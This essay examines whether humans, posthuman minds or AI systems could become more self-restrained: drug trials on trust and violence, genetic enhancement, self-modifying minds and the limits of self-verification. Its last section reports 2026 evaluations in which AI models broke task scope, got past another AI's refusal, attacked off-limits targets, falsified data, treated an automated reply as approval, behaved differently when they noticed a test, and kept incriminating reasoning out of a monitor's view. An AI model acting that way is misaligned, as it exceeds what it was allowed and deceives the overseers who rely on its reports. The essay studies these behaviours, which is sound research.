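Oxytocin is a hormone that helps mothers of many species bond with their young. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) had male students sniff either oxytocin or a placebo and then play a game with real money. An investor could send some or all of his money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. The 29 investors given oxytocin sent 17 per cent more on average than the 29 given the placebo, and 13 of them sent everything, compared with six in the placebo group.

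Other researchers struggled to confirm that oxytocin increases trust. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, twice failed to reproduce the result of a different experiment, which measured trust by how securely people closed an envelope containing their private information. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *Oxytocin and Trust*, tested 677 men and did not find the increase they had predicted for players who had met beforehand. They saw a possible effect among distrustful men who had not met, but they had not predicted it. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 people and found no effect. After adding data from 321 people in the 2020 study, they concluded that any effect was too small for most laboratories to study.

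In August 2026, a team including Ernst Fehr, one of the original experimenters, published a test of the hint about distrustful men. Among 359 such men, those given oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. This is better evidence than the 2005 result because the sample was much larger and the researchers had stated their hypothesis in advance. The finding still needs an independent test, since Kroll and colleagues found no sign that a person's usual level of trust made a difference.

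Even if the effect is real, it is of limited use for preventing catastrophes. In the 2005 experiment, strangers who had sniffed oxytocin returned no more money than those who had not. The hormone made people more willing to trust but no more trustworthy. Two rival governments might be safer if they trusted each other more, but more trusting people would also be easier to extort.

### From the laboratory to the street

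Choices made on a computer for small sums, an hour or two after a dose, are very different from everyday conduct. The best test of conduct so far is an Australian trial, *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025), which studied 630 impulsive men with at least two convictions for violence. All the men took sertraline, which works on serotonin much as citalopram does, for four weeks, and then about half switched to a placebo without knowing it. The researchers checked court records rather than relying on the men's own reports of improvement.

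Within a year, courts had convicted 22.6 per cent of the sertraline group and 22.5 per cent of the placebo group of a new violent offence. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of a third. Most men had stopped taking the tablets properly by then, which would hide some of any benefit. Both groups received help from nurses and psychologists, which may have reduced any further benefit from the drug.

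The questionnaire results looked much more encouraging, but scores improved just as much on the placebo as on sertraline. Among the men who filled in the questionnaires again after 22 weeks, impulsiveness scores had dropped by about 18 points from a typical starting score of 85, and anger had fallen too. An earlier trial had reported similar improvements after three months of sertraline, but it had no placebo group for comparison.

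In one promising result, courts convicted 28.2 per cent of the sertraline group of domestic violence offences over two years, compared with 35.7 per cent of the placebo group. But the researchers chose the two-year comparison after the trial, and the difference at one year could have been due to chance. If another trial confirms the two-year difference, the drug would prevent much suffering in families, though we would still learn little about people who plan their violence.

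### Changing genes

*Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) points out that Persson and Savulescu's proposal also includes genetic selection and engineering. Twin studies suggest that genes explain much of the difference between people in self-control, but do not identify which genes. In rare cases, a single gene can matter a great deal. In 1993, researchers described a Dutch family in which several men had both a broken gene for the enzyme MAOA and impulsive aggression. Repairing the gene would help families like that one, but most people's version already works. Ordinary differences in temperament come from thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and many of these variants also affect other traits.

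Parents might instead choose between embryos. Suppose a genetic test could predict 5 per cent of the differences between people in self-control, and parents always picked the highest-scoring of five embryos. Siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do, so the average gain would be only about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for a typical childhood programme. A child born next year would also not be old enough to lead most governments until the 2060s or later, and she might use her self-control to pursue harmful aims.

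### What kindness would leave unsolved

Many disasters happen because people fail to coordinate, and critics doubt that making individuals kinder would prevent them. How much it would help depends on how far the harm exceeds the gain. Suppose someone gains £1 from an act that does £2 of harm, spread thinly across the world. She will refrain only if she cares about strangers at least half as much as about herself, which would be a large effect for any drug. If the act does £100 of harm, caring 1 per cent as much is enough. A small rise in kindness could therefore prevent the most wasteful kinds of pollution, provided that people knew what harm they were doing.

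Kindness does less to restrain people who are afraid of each other. Two heads of government may both hate war, but if neither can be sure the other won't attack, each may still think about striking first to protect their own citizens. A drug that made them love their citizens more could make this worse. They lack a way to check on each other, such as inspections.

Persson and Savulescu reasonably answer in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* that they thought of biology as one measure alongside social and cultural ones, never as a single "magic bullet". For example, kinder voters might accept a costlier climate treaty, but someone would still have to negotiate it.

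*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that enhancement could reduce the threat from some malicious people but increase it from others. A man who wants to end humanity because he can't bear how much people and animals suffer would hardly be less dangerous if he felt that suffering more strongly.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is that people must keep the "freedom to fall", a phrase he takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* explains that he thinks autonomy depends on this freedom, and that virtue does too, because someone who can't do wrong deserves no credit for doing right.

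Persson and Savulescu tested this idea with an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the remaining loss of freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes an earlier version of their argument, which says that the law already forbids serious crimes and that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris questions whether anything that stops people from choosing to try to be good can count as moral enhancement.

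Harris has a point about the machine, because a murderer it stops still wants to kill. His objection is much weaker against a drug like citalopram. People who took it could still choose to hurt the stranger for money, and often did. Someone born gentle is no less free than a bully, so it is hard to see why someone made gentler by a tablet would be less free. Even if Harris is right and enhancement would be bad for people in one way, it might still prevent a catastrophe.

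### Who would take it

A treatment can prevent a catastrophe only if it reaches the people who might cause one. People ask their doctors for GLP-1 drugs because their appetite bothers them, but a terrorist's hatred may not bother him, so he may never seek treatment. One such person can cause a catastrophe even if many others are careful.

The Australian trial shows how hard it is to keep dangerous men in treatment, even when they volunteer and have their expenses paid. A further 166 men started taking sertraline but never reached the main part of the trial, mostly because they lost touch or interest. Courts convicted about 33 per cent of these men of violence within a year, compared with 22.5 per cent of those who went on to the placebo. The men who left were more dangerous to begin with, having worse records and more anger, so their higher conviction rate doesn't show that leaving the trial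 made them violent.

A drug could greatly reduce the total hazard, but the effect depends on who takes it. Suppose that a tenth of all actors account for nine-tenths of the danger, and that the drug halves the P of anyone who takes it. If everyone took it, the hazard would halve, which is equal to about 23 years of progress at the earlier target of a 3 per cent yearly fall in P. If a tenth of the dangerous group and nine-tenths of everyone else took it, the hazard would fall by only 9 per cent, equal to about three years of progress.

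For this reason, Persson and Savulescu once argued that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory for everyone. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes that their later work moved away from this view. Compulsion brings back Russell's dilemma, because those who control the treatment would need the restraint it is meant to supply. Russell expected a small ruling group to make its own children commanding and workers' children obedient, while keeping everyone fierce towards foreigners. He also warned scientists that ordinary officials, not people like themselves, would run their reforms.

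Governments would also have to trust each other. A government that made its soldiers gentle would want proof that its rivals had done the same, and the secret Soviet germ weapons programme shows how much a government can hide. Enforcing the treatment within a country would be just as demanding. A state that could make every citizen take a daily tablet could probably also monitor every laboratory that handles dangerous germs, which would protect people more directly without altering their minds.

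A more modest scheme would require treatment only for people in certain jobs, such as missile crews or scientists who work with lethal viruses. Armed forces and laboratories already screen such staff, and anyone who objected could work elsewhere. If researchers found a drug that made people less likely to act rashly under pressure, without making them slower or more trusting of bad orders, this would be the most practical way to use it. The scheme would not reach someone growing a virus in secret, and no employer could require a president who can order a launch alone to take the drug.

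## Would posthuman or part-machine minds govern themselves better?

Drugs and embryo selection would leave the human brain much as evolution made it. Some writers have imagined going further by joining brains to machinery, redesigning a whole species or building new minds from scratch. This would help more if people's lack of restraint is peculiar to humans than if any intelligent creature would share it.

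### Whether the trouble is peculiar to primates

In 1964, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that human intelligence might be a great handicap in the long run, and pointed to the danger of nuclear war. *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) discusses this suggestion and argues that intelligence becomes a problem only in combination with aggression, territoriality and a preference for one's own tribe. It attributes these human traits to the particular path our evolution took, and suggests that a species that came to technology by another path might be born better at solving coordination problems.

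Such traits vary even among apes. In 2014, the anthropologist Michael Wilson and colleagues counted 152 known or suspected killings of chimpanzees by other chimpanzees, but only one suspected killing by bonobos, their closest relatives. Observers had watched chimpanzees for more than four times as long, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Intelligent animals therefore need not be prone to killing each other, though the comparison doesn't show how bonobos would behave if they had armies.

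However, natural selection favors any creature that gets more than its rivals, so many different evolutionary paths could lead to rivalry. For this reason, Vinn expects every intelligent species to have dangerous drives. We have only one technological species to study, so nobody can say which view is right.

Janković and colleagues take their most extreme case from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which a single living ocean covers almost an entire planet. Such a creature has no neighbours to fight. But critics of such ideas, starting with the biologist Richard Dawkins, have objected that nothing stops parts of a planet-sized organism from taking its benefits and giving nothing back, as cancer cells do in a body. Janković and colleagues answer that planets with many such parts would tend to die out, leaving the well-integrated ones. If so, the survivors would govern themselves well, but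 only because many others had failed.

### Bernal's linked brains

Bernal thought humans could get past their limits by discarding most of the body. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, he imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons put his brain in a short cylinder, supply it with blood by machine and connect its nerves to instruments. He can then sense X-rays, pick up radio and work machinery by will alone. Bernal expected people's bodies and psychology to limit their development eventually, which would give this part-machine mind the advantage.

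He thought the next step would be to connect brains to each other, since a signal that can pass from a nerve to a machine can also pass to another brain. The linked minds would share memories and feelings but keep some individuality, and new members would replace those who died. Each would feel more devoted to the whole than the most fanatical member of a religious sect.

That might end quarrels within a compound mind, but Bernal thought distance would probably keep several such minds separate, and that they might come into conflict. Russell's worry about disciplined groups would then apply even more strongly. French parents had kept their families small whatever the nation wanted, but a compound mind might have no members with such stubborn private wishes.

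Bernal also expected these beings to control their feelings deliberately and call up whatever mood suited the task. A commander could switch off her anger before she answered an insult. She would not need self-control in the strict sense, because she would have no impulse to resist.

He warned that this power would be extremely dangerous for people as they are now, because most would probably choose to stay in a state of ecstasy. Some evidence supports him. In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. One patient proves little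 about everyone else, but her case shows that a person can lose control over her use of a device that changes how she feels.

Bernal hoped that future people would learn that happiness is not the purpose of life, but he gave no reason to think they would learn it before they could control their own feelings.

### The same brain in a different box

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a note signed CRS on Bernal's book, calls the argument for the cylinder balderdash. He argues that the body is no obstacle, since ordinary people could operate the same machinery with their hands. The man in the cylinder would also keep his old brain, so it is unclear how he could escape its psychological limits. Shalizi expects him to think worse than other people and perhaps go mad, because brain and body evolved together and anything that upsets one upsets the other, as happens in a fever.

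His point about the brain holds for the cylinder, since a vengeful man with X-ray vision is still vengeful. It applies less to linked minds and controllable feelings, because those would change how the brain works.

The prediction of madness is more doubtful. In a survey published in 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues questioned people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy. Their bodies still send hormones and some sensations to the brain, so their position is much less extreme than that of Bernal's physiologist. Even so, a mind can evidently cope with losing most of its control over the body. Bernal admitted that surgeons would alter the body without knowing how this would affect the mind, and that the changes might wreck the whole person.

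### A species that redesigns itself

In *Votum separatum*, an extract from the English translation of his *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (2013) imagines a different path, in a world so unstable that its inhabitants cannot control it. They develop biological technology before physical technology and alter themselves to suit their surroundings, whereas humans would alter the surroundings. Lem calls this a planned and directed "autoevolution". He contrasts it with human civilization, which could destroy the planet's living things within hours but struggles with a fairly hard winter.

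Such a species would learn to change its own drives before it could build a bomb. For humans, the order was reversed, which is much of what Russell and Schiller complained about. But a species that can give itself thicker fur will not necessarily give itself more patience, and Lem does not claim that it would. Its members would also have to agree on the changes, because if one nation made its children gentle and its neighbour made its children fierce, the fierce ones might take over the planet.

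### What designers could build in

A designed mind could have three advantages over an evolved one. First, its makers might be able to inspect its motives, whereas voters have to guess a politician's motives from speeches. Engineers can already read every number inside an AI model, although they can interpret only some of them as anything like motives. Second, its makers could edit a harmful drive directly. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) gives the example of drivers who fall asleep at the wheel because human instincts allow sleep when little is happening. People can only work around this instinct, for example by drinking coffee, but a mind that could rewrite itself could remove it. Third, its makers could test a copy in thousands of simulated crises before they trusted the original with anything dangerous.

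These advantages bear on premise 2, the claim that self-control does not accumulate as technology does. Unlike a child, a copied mind would start with all the patience of the original. If designers improved each version a little, restraint could improve from one generation to the next, as steam engines did.

The same ability to change could also make things worse. Value drift is an unintended change in an agent's goals as it learns, modifies itself or builds successors. A mind has some reason to prevent it, because it judges future changes by its present values. A vegetarian, for example, might refuse a pill that would make her love steak. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that self-modification is harmless to an idealized agent's goals if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present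 goals. Real minds foresee only some of the effects, so their goals could still drift.

A mind's behavior can also get worse while its goal stays the same. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how a self-improving system's true performance can fall when it relies on an imperfect measure of success. Suppose an AI adviser improves itself by seeking higher ratings from customers, who tend to prefer flattery. Each new version could please customers more while giving worse advice, even though its goal hasn't changed.

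*SAHOO* (2026) proposes to catch drift early with an index that combines several signs of change between versions, such as shifts in vocabulary. The limit on acceptable change is set using test data. Its developers tested the index on three types of benchmark task. An index like this could give useful warnings, but a mind's vocabulary and goals might each change without the other.

A mind that can edit its drives might also tamper with its reward, the signal that measures how well it is doing. If a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever its camera sees no dirt, it can earn that reward more easily by covering the camera than by cleaning. Eubanks asks what would stop people from permanently switching off pain or hunger if they could. The woman with the electrode could control one such signal, and using that control took over her life.

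Another problem with copying minds is that the copies share their faults. Suppose two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that both go wrong is one in 10,000 if they make their mistakes independently, but one in 100 if they are identical minds looking at the same evidence, in which case the second officer adds no protection. Shared faults would help in Sotos's model, though, where the first use ends everything, because a thousand copies that could only go wrong together would be no more dangerous than one.

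Copies protect a civilization that needs just one of them to survive, provided they fail separately. Eubanks illustrates this with hard drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of lasting the year. If the owner replaces the failed drives and adds one extra each year, the data have about a 29 per cent chance of surviving for ever. But if something has even a small constant chance each year of destroying every drive at once, the data will eventually be lost. A fault shared by all copies of a mind could pose the same danger.

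### Why a mind cannot fully predict itself

A mind that rewrites itself would want to know that it will never rewrite itself into something suicidal. Its most basic safeguard, which Eubanks calls Rule Zero, is never to choose self-destruction. Because the mind can change its rules, it must check whether any future situation would lead it to drop Rule Zero. Each change of rules could lead to others, so it must check those too, and so on.

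Eubanks links this to the halting problem. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. Applied to Rule Zero, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that can examine any self-modifying mind and always say correctly whether it will ever drop Rule Zero.
2. An engineer builds a mind that contains this checker and runs it on the mind's own program.
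3. If the checker predicts that the mind will drop the rule, the mind keeps it for ever. If the checker predicts that the mind will keep the rule, the mind drops it at once.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs will eventually do, so a checker for cruelty or greed would fail in the same way.

The proof rules out a checker that works for *every* possible mind, but people may still be able to check a particular mind, especially one whose makers kept it simple for that purpose. Eubanks quotes the computer scientist Byron Cook, who thought that tools might one day settle the question for 99.9 per cent of programs written by people. A cautious designer could also manage without a perfect checker by forbidding every change that the tool failed to approve, though she would lose some harmless improvements.

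Eubanks also argues that a mind would need to be more complex than itself to predict its own behaviour. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) similarly argue that an agent inside the world must rely on models small enough to fit inside the agent, and must reason about itself as part of that world. These limits rule out perfect foresight but not useful forecasts. For example, a person can predict that they will be asleep at three in the morning without simulating every cell in their brain.

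Eubanks goes too far when he tries to turn the halting problem into a probability of suicide. He uses Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, which nobody can fully compute. But no one would build a mind by choosing its program at random, so Ω doesn't measure the risk of suicide in a carefully designed one. Humans are no better placed, since they cannot fully predict themselves either.

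### Why a mind cannot easily trust its successor

A second difficulty arises when a mind wants proof that a successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky introduced online in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They used "tiling" to describe agents that approve building similar agents with similar goals, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

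Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may take an action, such as opening a valve, only when it has proved that the action is safe. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules. The assistant reports that it has proved the valve safe to open, but the machine can't act on the report, even though it knows that the assistant never makes a mistake in applying the rules.

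The machine has learned that a proof exists. To conclude that the valve is safe, it must also know that whatever its rules prove is true. If it could prove that about its own rules, it would have proved that they never lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if rules of this kind are consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, they cannot prove their own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies this to single statements. A system can prove "if these rules prove this statement, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore trust itself only about statements it can already prove.

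The machine could check every line of its successor's proof, but that would defeat the purpose of building one that can think of things the machine can't. It could instead prove that a successor with weaker rules of reasoning is reliable, but then each generation would have to reason by weaker rules than the one before, making this a poor method of self-improvement.

Weaver points out that programmers could solve the simplest cases by letting the machine act whenever it can establish that a proof of safety exists. This fails in harder cases, such as when the machine can establish that each of infinitely many cases has a safety proof but cannot prove that all of them are safe. Weaver's solution replaces truth with "assertibility", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. Gödel's result does not prevent a system from showing that everything it proves is assertible. *Löb-Safe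 Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief and offers two new logics that avoid it.

Löb's obstacle rules out one kind of guarantee that successors will be trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that they will be untrustworthy. People trust surgeons because of their training and record, without a formal proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties.

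Yudkowsky still had a good reason to want proof. If each self-modification carries the same small chance of disaster, the risk builds up over many modifications, as a steady yearly hazard does over centuries. He admitted that his idealized agents were very far from a realistic AI. One critic replied to his post that there were so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them was unlikely to be relevant.

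### An AI that refuses to build a stronger one

A mind that does not trust its successors might restrain itself for that reason. Gans (2018) makes this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* about Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a very intelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips turns all of Earth into paperclip factories.

Gans models a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is the strongest and always wants more metal, it takes everything. He then supposes that the AI starts out weak and must spend resources to become stronger. It keeps doing so as long as a slight increase in strength lets it seize resources worth more than those it spends. If that holds at every level of strength up to that of the strongest human, the AI again ends up with everything.

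The result reverses if, as Gans assumes, an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. The paperclip AI then has the same control problem as its human makers. By Gans's definition, an agent has a control problem if a new AI has different interests, wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker have between them, and is stronger than the agent. A specialist in power meets all three conditions. To increase its power, it would keep taking resources, including the paperclip AI's, until the paperclip AI made no paperclips. Because the paperclip AI foresees this, it never switches the specialist on.

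An AI that declined to build a specialist in power would still switch on a specialist in research, which has no power to seize anything. The research AI would not build a specialist in power either, because it would lose its own resources. All these AIs would stay weak and get what they needed through trade. They would not need patience or kindness to regulate themselves, only the ability to foresee that they would lose their resources otherwise.

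Gans acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on these assumptions. If an AI could become stronger without turning into a different agent, and could commit its future self to its original goal, it would have nobody to fear and would seize everything. It also wouldn't hold back if it could give its specialist exactly the right goal. Gans doubts that this would be easy, because a power-seeking AI could never be sure its job was finished and so might never agree to stop. But an AI that became better at controlling its successors would have less reason to refrain from building them.

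His AI is also certain that it would lose control. Suppose it thought instead that it had some chance of keeping control, and that success would bring it a million times as many paperclips. If it cared only about the average number of paperclips it could expect, it would take the gamble at any chance better than one in a million, even if it judged the odds correctly.

Suppose a paperclip AI could double its output by building a successor, but would lose everything if the successor escaped its control. Building it would make sense only if the AI had a better than even chance of keeping control. An AI that put its chance at 60 per cent when the true figure was 10 per cent would build the successor and probably lose everything. Humans would lose either way, because even a perfectly controlled successor would seize their resources for the paperclip AI.

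Rivals weaken the restraint further. Gans assumes only one AI at the start, so it can safely do nothing. If there were two, one might think it had a 30 per cent chance of controlling a stronger successor, which would protect its resources but gain it nothing more. Without a rival, it would not build one. But if it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival will build such a successor and take everything, it has a 20 per cent chance of keeping its resources if it refrains and a 30 per cent chance if it builds. Both AIs could reason this way and build successors that neither wanted.

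Gans's argument also does not cover what people might do. It shows only that an AI with some other goal would not switch on an AI that seeks power. A general who wanted power could order one directly, and he might be as wrong as any machine about his ability to control it.

### Whether wiser beings dare more

Bernal ended his chapter on the future of these minds by arguing that greater wisdom would not make them safer, because they would also know more, want more and dare more.

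Economists and psychologists have studied a smaller version of this idea, called risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had cancelled out almost all the benefit of compulsory safety devices. In *Target Risk* (1994), the psychologist Gerald Wilde describes a three-year trial in Munich in which taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them. The drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply.

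Later evidence suggests that people usually compensate only in part, if at all. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat belt laws in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and saw no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly. Airline safety also improved far faster than passenger numbers grew.

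But Bernal was thinking of people who want more, which is different from people who become careless. American roads show how wanting more can use up much of a gain in safety. Deaths per mile driven fell by more than three-quarters between 1966 and 2023, but yearly deaths fell only from about 51,000 to about 41,000, because there were more Americans and each drove about twice as far on average.

Even here the danger fell, whereas Bernal claimed that it would not. He would be right only if each new ambition added at least as much risk as greater wisdom removed. That could happen if these beings kept acquiring new wants, as he expected. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society would never give up enough consumption to survive if its new wants kept extra consumption almost as valuable as before.

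Studies of drivers can't settle how posthuman or part-machine minds would behave, because drivers mostly want to get home. Bernal thought daring and experiment were the essential quality of life, and worth the risk of destruction. A mind that agreed with him might have perfect self-control and still risk everything as part of a considered plan.

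## Do AI systems show more restraint as they become more capable?

Researchers cannot yet test a posthuman mind, but they can give a weaker and a stronger AI model the same task and count how often each breaks the rules. They made many such comparisons in 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real organisations. The results are relevant to Bernal's warning that wiser beings would dare more, and to whether premise 2 is true only of human minds.

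### What restraint means in a machine

For current AI systems, self-regulation can mean keeping to the authorised task. A model asked to test one company's network, for example, should leave other companies' networks alone. Self-regulation can also mean not taking a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the answers to an exam instead of working them out. In a job that lasts hours, it can mean pursuing one goal throughout.

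These tests measure self-regulation rather than self-control in the strict sense, because a model can pass or fail them without anything like a person's struggle with temptation. A model that fails may have misread or lost track of its instructions. When a model succeeds, it may have had no impulse to overcome, just as someone who dislikes sugar needs no self-control in a sweet shop. Some models do write out reasoning that looks like a struggle, noting that an action might break the rules before taking it. But that text is an incomplete record of what produced the action, and many lapses come with no such reasoning.

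### Whether stronger models cheat more

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared several models on hacking exercises. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside the scope of the exercise or broke the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

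AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that how a company trains a model matters a great deal. But with so few models, a weak trend would be easy to miss. The true rates may also be higher, because the automated monitor may have overlooked some cheating. Asking the models would not have reliably uncovered the rest, since they did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

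AISI also warned that cheating could do more damage as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. A mistake in the set-up had made one exercise impossible to solve. The model working on it was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's own test systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no harm, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

Cheating can even make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), a non-profit group that measures AI capabilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that Sol scored 11.3 hours if cheating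 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. These results leave it unclear where Sol belongs on a scale of either capability or restraint.

### Sol and Astra

The fullest comparison is between Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra is much better at hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports an average success rate on long hacking scenarios of 59 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for Sol.

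OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many tests of whether the two models respect limits. In one, a second AI refuses to let the model take an action, and the model can accept the refusal or try to get around it. In another, the model encounters a warning or blocked access during office work. A third gives the model a very difficult hacking problem when there is an easier target nearby, on a system it isn't allowed to attack. The table shows the results. The last one is from AISI, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

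| Conduct | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past another AI's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Kept trying after a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the easier, off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same, with a rule about when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
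| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack on outside software, in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Most of these results favour the more capable model. OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after training Astra, so it can't have trained Astra on them. In the third row, Astra left the off-limits target alone even though it solved its assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time. Inability is an unlikely explanation, because the target was about as difficult as the easier problems in the same set, and Astra is the stronger hacker.

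The rule about asking first works like a commitment device imposed by someone else. It cut Sol's unwanted outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra, which already caused few.

In AISI's test, by contrast, the newer models showed less restraint. The test simulated a security exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block attacks, and the models could not reach any real system. Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

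Completing an attack takes skill as well as a lack of restraint, so GPT-5.5's clean record may partly reflect a lack of skill. Astra succeeded slightly more than twice as often as Sol on Irregular's scenarios, but completed more than four times as many attacks in AISI's simulation. If Astra's advantage in skill was the same in both tests, it must also have attempted attacks about twice as often as Sol in the simulation. That is only a rough guess, because the tasks were different.

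Astra also asked for permission before many of its attacks, which neither older model did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In a subset of the runs, chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often broke them. In Gillebaart's terms, it was monitoring its conduct but failing to act on what it found.

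### Unclear instructions

Some of these lapses may come from vague instructions. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when AISI did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly.

The same question arose in 2026, when agents in a routine AISI test took what AISI called unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but did not specify how they could use the open internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible cause.

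Clearer instructions are easy to give and evidently very effective. But a locksmith asked to open a customer's safe doesn't need to be told to leave the neighbours' safes alone. Nobody can list every forbidden act in advance, especially for a system that finds methods its users have not thought of, so it matters how a model behaves when its instructions don't cover a situation.

### Good behaviour under observation

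A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the falsified-data test in the table. It found that at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests and said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

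In AISI's simulation, the same awareness might have made Astra look worse than it is. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, it might leave real ones alone. AISI can't rule this out, but notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

To get closer to normal use, OpenAI had Sol and Astra each redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models. A monitor checking for misconduct flagged serious lapses, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53 per cent. The fall was about 57 per cent among tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

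A more serious problem is that the monitor judged conduct by reading the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there and better at controlling what it writes. If the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's lapses, some of the 53 per cent drop would reflect missed lapses rather than better conduct. The tests that score a model's actions do not have this weakness, and most of them show larger improvements.

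If the real rate is 34 in 54,218, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would still see about 630 serious flags daily.

### What training can change

Astra's better results don't show that capability itself brings restraint, because OpenAI also changed the training. It had Astra work through many examples of how its written principles apply, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI did not build training exercises that imitated the test with the off-limits target, so Astra's perfect score on that test suggests that it applied a general lesson to a new case. It evidently did not do so in AISI's simulation, and human self-control is similarly inconsistent.

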